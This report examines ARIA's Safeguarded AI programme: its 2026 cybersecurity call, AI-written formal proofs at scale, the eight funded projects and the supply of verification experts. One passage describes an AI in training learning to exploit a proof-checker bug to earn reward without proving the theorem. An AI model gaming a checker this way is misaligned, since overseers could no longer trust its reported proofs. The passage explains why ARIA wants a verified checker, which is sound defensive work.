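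| Software engineering | Experimental research code | Production-grade software | New |
| Judgement about threat models | Not requested | Part of the selection criteria | New |
| Use of AI | Not required | Central to the work | New |
| Getting software adopted | Not requested | Part of the selection criteria | New |

The 2026 call left out category theory and imprecise probability, but both remained in the programme, which continued to pay theorists through its tooling area. ARIA used the 2024 call to seek a language for world models of almost anything, including power grids and epidemics, and the 2026 call to find out what teams could verify with existing methods and tools.

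The cybersecurity call also deals with a much simpler world model. ARIA limited it to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending data to a computer. A program follows definite rules, so a team can in principle describe all its possible behaviour, whereas nobody can list everything that affects electricity demand. A typical claim about a program is that something never happens, with no probability attached. Cryptography is an exception, because its proofs usually put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. ARIA wanted a proof of this kind for the protocol in its TLS example, and the eRHL logic on its tooling list could help with that.

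By ARIA's estimate, this simplification leaves out most of the damage from cyberattacks, because pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of it. The rest involves methods such as tampering with a supplier's software or phishing, where the attacker deceives a person. Even a perfect proof about a login server would not stop an attacker who tricked an employee into giving away a password.

The selection criteria changed too, even where their names stayed the same. A "differentiated" project was one unlike work elsewhere in 2024, but in 2026 it had to use AI to do something that people could not practically do alone. "Responsible" now covered honesty about the limits of a proof as well as ethical and legal risks. ARIA added team strength to the intrinsic motivation criterion and called the quality of the teams one of its central investments, because the teams' targets would keep changing.

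ARIA also made it easier for applicants to find partners. The theory call had offered only personal introductions, but in 2026 applicants could list their expertise on a shared platform and look for people with the skills they lacked. This matters for teams of two to four because few people are likely to be expert in both operating systems and proof assistants.

### The cost of a proof

Formal verification used to take too much work for teams this small. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to ARIA, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in a six-week building period. Verifying CompCert, a C compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

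ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, with 12,504 formal specifications, as evidence that AI was lowering this cost. For each specification, off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and a machine-checked proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an SMT solver, while Lean usually requires more of the proof to be written out.

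These rates describe only what models could do in 2025. They also leave out part of a blue team's work, because the models were given specifications and a blue team has to write its own.

Ammann described a more realistic case in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Earlier in 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used a general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a very common compression library, into Lean. It then proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always gives back the original.

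The theorem is useful but shows how much a specification can leave out. A program that copies every file without compressing it would satisfy the same requirement. The requirement also covers only files the program itself has compressed, while an attacker would probably send a damaged file that no compressor would produce. Someone has to notice these omissions, which is a separate task from finding the proof.

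AI has made proofs easier to produce, and they matter more because it has also made attacks easier. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, but Ammann points out that they also have to install each fix, often on old systems that they cannot easily switch off. An attacker needs only one way in. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, including those nobody has found.

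### Large proofs in late 2026

By the autumn, AI was writing proofs on a much larger scale than the seL4 proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the formal methods company Theorem, proved security properties of the machine code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

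The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. At CompCert's pace, writing that much would have taken people about 10,800 person-years. The comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because machine-written proofs can be much longer than necessary, and a security property may be far narrower than the full description of seL4's behaviour. Even so, nobody could check the proofs by reading them, since that would take almost six years at one line per second without sleep.

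Specialists at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have worked on verifying compiled programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux program does when it runs on an ordinary 64-bit x86 processor, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic and V12 chose machine code so that they would not have to trust a compiler, and x86 because it is so widely used, although its instructions are harder to model than those of newer designs. Leip credits a combination of frontier models and expert human guidance, so the experts were still necessary, at least for a first proof of this kind.

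Google DeepMind has a similar system, AlphaProof Code, which proves facts about compiled software, according to TWiT's podcast summary *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

AI has also written very large proofs in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

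### From writing proofs to checking specifications

These results suggest that a project now needs far fewer people to write proofs line by line. It still needs people who can direct the agents, for example by dividing a proof into parts or choosing a better way to state a theorem. Total demand for such people could rise, because organisations that previously couldn't afford a proof may now want one.

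The mathematical examples are weaker evidence of the demand for people who write specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries before anyone proved it. An SSH server can't be specified in one line. Its specification has to cover two long technical standards, damaged messages and simultaneous events, and the people writing it may disagree about what the standards mean.

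Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their example is an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a piece of Anthropic's software in formal languages, and it produced 16 sets of changes fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but don't think it shows the software is correct. If an AI writes both the model and the specification, it can prove something true about a model that doesn't match the software.

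Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Ammann, whose programme depends on AI making proofs easier to produce, also wrote that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

AI can help with specifications too, and ARIA asked applicants how they would use it for this. A model can turn a published standard into a first draft or suggest forgotten requirements. It can also test a draft by writing obviously wrong programs and checking whether the specification rejects them. The program that copies files without compressing them would expose the gap in the zlib theorem. Someone still has to recognise that copying is wrong. That is easy for compression, but recognising errors in a company's access policy may take a long conversation with the people who run its network.

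AI may also let security specialists do work that once required an expert in proof assistants. To prepare for a review of the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and proves that they ran correctly, the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that these included a Lean model of the machine and 95 machine-checked proofs about its core library. The tools also helped uncover that a check was missing, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money. The reviewers' knowledge of attacks helped them decide what to build and what to look for, which is close to the combination of skills that ARIA wanted.

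People who build proof checkers may also become more important. If a company rewards an AI in training for every proof that a checker accepts, the AI can learn to exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. ARIA therefore listed a verified checker among its targets. The proof assistant HOL Light already has one, but ARIA considers a fast, fully verified checker for Lean's richer logic an open problem.

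### The eight projects

ARIA announced £22m for the eight projects, an average of £2.75m each. One of them may be the red team, which leaves at least seven blue teams. ARIA had expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at a time, so the red team will need more people or more automation to attack every system thoroughly in one week.

The announcement says the projects could, for example, contain AI agents or protect the code on millions of Android devices. Containing agents resembles ARIA's example of a runtime that limits an agent to the permissions it holds, and requires experts in operating systems and access control. Protecting Android code requires engineers who can make proved components work on phones from many manufacturers and persuade others to adopt them.

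The call was mainly about software components, but ARIA describes the projects as covering hardware too. Hardware verification is an established specialism with its own tools, so including it further broadens the programme's expertise.

Some of the theorists' skills would fit this work well. Nobuko Yoshida's session types would be useful for SSH and TLS, because much of what a team must prove about those protocols concerns the order of messages. Mirco Giacobbe's group has already used AI to verify hardware designs. The category theorists' methods for joining models are less relevant to the blue teams' early work, but could become useful when a team wants to combine several verified components into one system.

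Applicants in the autumn round were due to hear the result on 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. A team that started work in early January would have time for five full cycles before the projects end.

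## What do the awards show about the supply of people?

ARIA made more awards than it had planned in both the theory call and the cybersecurity call. The other rounds stayed close to plan, as far as anyone outside the agency can tell, except that nobody received the £18m for machine learning:

| Funding round | Awards planned | Awards made |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | 10–16 | 22 |
| Applications, first phase | About 10 | 9 |
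| Sociotechnical integration, first phase | 2–6 | 6 |
| Tooling | 3–6 | Unpublished; five organisations known |
| Machine learning, planning phase | Up to 5 | "A handful" |
| Machine learning, main award | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 3–6 building teams, 1 attacking team | 8 |

ARIA was already funding all 22 theory teams in October 2024, according to its *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), so none of them joined in a later round. There are nine applications teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford leads two of them.

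Suppose a funder can afford 22 grants. If 22 proposals are good enough, it makes 22 awards, and if 200 are good enough, it still makes 22. If only 12 are good enough, it makes 12 and has money left over. In general,

awards = min(fundable proposals, budget ÷ average grant)

The number of awards is therefore only a lower limit on the number of fundable proposals. Unspent money would be better evidence of a shortage, but ARIA does not appear to have published how much of each round's budget it spent. Whether a proposal is fundable is also a matter of judgement, and a funder that wants to spend its budget can lower its standards.

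Smaller grants could explain the extra awards in the theory call. If ARIA kept to its £3.5m budget, the 22 awards averaged about £159,000, 27% less than the roughly £219,000 that 16 awards would have averaged. ARIA also had a reason to start with many small projects, since the first phase was exploratory. Fifteen projects were still active in August 2026, which was within the range ARIA first planned.

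Smaller grants only partly explain the cybersecurity awards, because ARIA also spent £22m instead of the £20m it had announced. If one of the eight projects is the attacking team and receives the advertised £2m to £3m, the building teams receive an average of £2.7m to £2.9m each, towards the lower end of the advertised £2.5m to £3.5m. A funder short of good proposals has little reason to raise its budget, so the increase is the best sign in any of the rounds that ARIA had more good applicants than it expected. However, ARIA has kept the call open and says it may fund nobody in a given quarter. It may expect better teams to form, or it may still lack a team for some kind of software it wants to protect.

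The known tooling contracts, with Obsidian Systems and Ink & Switch, total about £7.2m. If both came out of the original £14.2m, they used about half of it, leaving room for about two more of the same average size. Funding many more than four would have required some far smaller awards.

### Experts from older fields

Perhaps the experts already existed and ARIA's money changed what they worked on. The timing of the theory awards supports this. ARIA opened the call on 11 April 2024 and introduced the winners on 25 October. A doctorate in mathematics takes at least three years, so nobody could have trained for the work between those dates. Nearly all the leads had also made their careers in older fields.

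The awards also went to places where those fields were already strong. Three of the 22 theory projects, or 14%, have a lead in Scotland, whose universities have been known for programming-language theory for decades. According to ARIA, Scotland received 1.9% of the agency's funding in 2025–26. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a share of projects and the second is a share of money from a different year, but the difference is large.

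"Redirected" may be too strong a word for some of the winners. Mirco Giacobbe was already working on certificates for neural networks and random systems, and Vanessa Kosoy on a mathematical theory of learning for AI safety. ARIA may have enabled them to do more of the same research or do it sooner. One could test this by comparing each lead's publications before and after the grant and checking whether the later ones cite other Creators' work. ARIA planned to ask about such influence in confidential surveys but does not appear to have released the results.

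If the money did redirect people, it took them from other work, and another ARIA programme now competes for some of them. Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely, ran a call covering formal AI security and the design and verification of protocols. The call was open to applicants in Britain and abroad, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. A protocol specialist such as Nobuko Yoshida would suit either programme, so adding up the awards from both might count the same people twice.

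### People who know both proofs and machine learning

Proving a theorem about a neural network requires an understanding of both neural networks and formal verification, and there may be few people who have both. Only three of the 25 theory leads (Abate, Giacobbe and Komendantskaya) had clearly combined the two fields before the programme.

Some of the same people also have roles in several parts of Safeguarded AI. Giacobbe leads a theory project and is one of three leads of a sociotechnical project on checking an AI system's safety without exposing private information, according to ARIA. Sam Staton leads a theory project and reportedly belonged to one of the machine-learning planning teams. Agustín Martínez Suñé, ARIA's own specialist in both verification and machine learning, came from Oxford and has published with Abate, whose Oxford group ARIA also funds.

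ARIA also seems to think the UK is short of this expertise, since it says on its page about the eight cybersecurity projects that success could build "durable UK capability at the intersection of formal methods and AI".

Most of this could have happened without a shortage of people. ARIA told theory applicants that they did not need to know machine learning, and most of the themes it invited came from category theory, so we would expect few machine-learning researchers on the list however many Britain had. Names may also recur because researchers who already hold an ARIA grant hear about the next call early, know what the Programme Director wants, and have colleagues in the programme to apply with. When ARIA asked for formal methods, security and AI together in 2026, it found more teams than it had planned for.

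Teams are easier to find than individuals with every skill. ARIA ran a platform to help cybersecurity applicants find partners, and it offered the same kind of help in the Scaling Trust call. The platform may therefore reflect how ARIA now runs calls that cross several fields, rather than a shortage of people who could cover everything alone.

Applications to another ARIA scheme suggest that many AI researchers would change fields if paid to. The Encode fellowship places AI researchers in British science laboratories, and ARIA reports more than 600 applications for a first group of 18 fellows. Most of the applicants had probably never used a proof assistant, so they are not verification experts, but they could be willing to learn.

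Formal methods may have a different kind of reserve in people who trained in the subject and then left it. Ammann wrote in SoTA Letters that the field had "never quite made the jump" from being useful in principle to being useful in practice. Few employers wanted proofs, so some people with this training presumably took ordinary engineering jobs. They would not appear in a list of grants or recent papers, but some might return for a well-paid post. How soon they became useful again would depend partly on how well they worked with AI that writes the proofs.

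### Organisations that can host the work

For the £18m machine-learning award, finding the right people might have been easier than finding an organisation to host them. The host had to be a British non-profit with strong security, an independent board and £3.6m pledged by other funders, and few existing organisations would have qualified.

This problem was milder in other parts of the programme. Ink & Switch had the people to build the software, but needed an interest-free loan to cover its costs between payments. The first theory awards led directly to two new organisations, which suggests that some of the researchers had no suitable employer in Britain.

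Yet plenty of people seem willing to start research organisations. Convergent Research, one of ARIA's partners, specialises in focused research organisations, which are set up like startups to produce tools or knowledge for public use. Its open call for new ones in Britain drew more than 90 proposals within weeks, according to ARIA, which has chosen two teams to fund. The proposals covered many sciences, and ARIA itself called them "high-quality", so it is unclear how many of the proposers could have run a secure AI laboratory. Still, given that response, a general shortage of founders is unlikely to explain the missing machine-learning host.

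Non-profits also received 28.5% of the agency's new funding in 2025–26, or about £63m of the £221m in new agreements. Most of that £63m could be a single £50m commitment to a laboratory run by CommonAI, a community interest company. So ARIA can find a non-profit to host a large project, though its conditions for the machine-learning host were unusually strict.

Dalrymple said he stopped because he saw less value in a dedicated team, whoever hosted it. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how many organisations could have met the conditions, and even weaker evidence of how many researchers could have done the work.

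### Who is missing from the lists

No theory project has a lead at the University of Cambridge, which has been a centre of research on proofs and programming languages for decades. Lawrence Paulson developed Isabelle, one of the best-known proof assistants, there. Cambridge's specialists may not have applied, may have been turned down, or may have joined another team. Without a Cambridge lead, the list can't be a census of British experts.

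The residence rules kept out more people, but it is hard to tell how many. Three of the 22 theory projects, or 14% by number, have leads at universities abroad, two in Tallinn and one in Pisa. Across the whole agency, teams outside the UK received 18% of funding in 2024, according to ARIA, and 14.6% in 2025–26. Since ARIA makes exceptions when Britain lacks an equally good team, a severe British shortage of these mathematicians should have pushed the theory figure well above the agency's average. The theory figure is no higher than the average, which is modest evidence that the shortage was no worse than in ARIA's other fields. With only 22 projects, though, two more foreign awards would have raised it to 23%.

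By contrast, only two of the six sociotechnical projects have a lead at a British university (Birmingham and Warwick). The other four belong to independent bodies such as the Institute for Law & AI and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. ARIA may have had fewer British candidates for this work, or people who study the governance of advanced AI may tend to work outside universities.

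The rules were even tighter for machine learning, because one secure British organisation was to do all the research. ARIA planned to involve foreign researchers through joint workshops, long visits and information-sharing arrangements, particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from Britain's security vetting for sensitive research. An expert who wanted to stay in Boston or Montreal could have advised the project in this way but would not have appeared in a list of awards.

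ARIA's choice of themes affected the lists too. Applicants describe themselves in the terms the funder asks for. Staton's project has "categorical probability" in its title, but he could equally have called himself a specialist in programming languages or statistics. If ARIA had opened with the cybersecurity call, its first list would have included many more security engineers, and an outsider might have concluded that Britain was short of category theorists.

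### Counts from outside the programme

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many people can do this kind of work, but author lists offer one substitute. The paper that set out guaranteed safe AI in May 2024 has 17 authors, including Dalrymple, Ammann and Bengio, who have all helped to run the programme. Of the other 14, only Abate leads one of the theory projects.

Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the larger the lake's population is likely to be. With 25 theory leads, 14 authors and one person on both lists, the method gives

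25 × 14 ÷ 1 = 350 people

This estimate is unreliable. If one more author had won a theory grant, it would have halved to 175, and without Abate there would be no estimate. The method also assumes that being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. But many of the authors were professors in America with little reason to apply for a short British grant, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Even a reliable estimate would count only people prominent enough to lead a project or sign a joint paper, not the students and engineers who do much of the work.

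Funding acknowledgements show that some of the specialists could find support elsewhere. Kosoy thanked three funders besides ARIA in a 2025 paper on learning, and the programme provided only part of the funding for Giacobbe and his colleagues' work on hardware. A count based on one funder's awards would therefore miss anyone who relied entirely on other funders.

Companies employ more of these people. Theorem, Zellic, Trail of Bits and Runtime Verification all sell or carry out verification work, and some of the largest proofs of 2026 came from firms and AI laboratories rather than ARIA's Creators. ARIA's awards could therefore be a poor guide to the skills that pay best, since someone with a good job in industry may not want a temporary post on a public grant. HASH was recruiting researchers in formal verification and reinforcement learning in May 2026, but vacancies do not show how many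 suitable people applied.

### New people or new employers?

Safeguarded AI created new places to work. In October 2024 ARIA said its funding had prompted the Topos Institute to open a British office and had led to the launch of GLAIVE in Glasgow. ARIA later described GLAIVE and Asterisk Labs, which studies the climate, as the country's first worker-owned cooperative research labs. ARIA also said that, across all its programmes, it had attracted eight international organisations to start operations in Britain in 2024.

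A new office does not mean that more people in the world can do the work. David Spivak helped found applied category theory long before Topos opened its British branch, and Jade Master was already a trained mathematician. Britain gained a local employer for such people, and the field benefited because they could spend their time on research without having to fit it around teaching.

These gains may not last. Topos's British branch gets most of its funding from ARIA, so it will need other support when the programme ends in late 2027. GLAIVE's theory project had closed by August 2026, although Baez expected Master to keep building Petri net software for the programme.

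Training would enlarge the pool more directly, but there is little public evidence of it. Martínez Suñé helps to run AISAR, a fellowship that prepares people for AI safety research, alongside his job at ARIA. ARIA mentions the fellowship in his biography but does not present it as part of Safeguarded AI. None of the 22 theory projects appears to be mainly about teaching. The reference document for the theorists' language could eventually serve as a textbook, though it would suit people who already know a good deal of mathematics.

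The junior researchers on the grants are the most likely additions to the field. A professor whose project closes usually still has a job and can continue the work, as Ohad Kammar has done at Edinburgh, but a postdoctoral researcher hired for one year has to find another post, perhaps in a different subject. ARIA includes only the leads in its public lists, so the lists can't be used to count how many junior researchers the programme employed or how many stayed.

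The applications teams lost the most obvious way to stay in the programme when ARIA turned to cybersecurity and cancelled their planned second phase. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extensions for a small number that had made exceptional progress. These teams had learned to describe industrial problems in terms the theorists could use, a skill that takes time to acquire and that few employers ask for specifically. HASH could use that skill in its work on the interfaces. ARIA does not appear to have announced which of the other teams, if any, received an extension.
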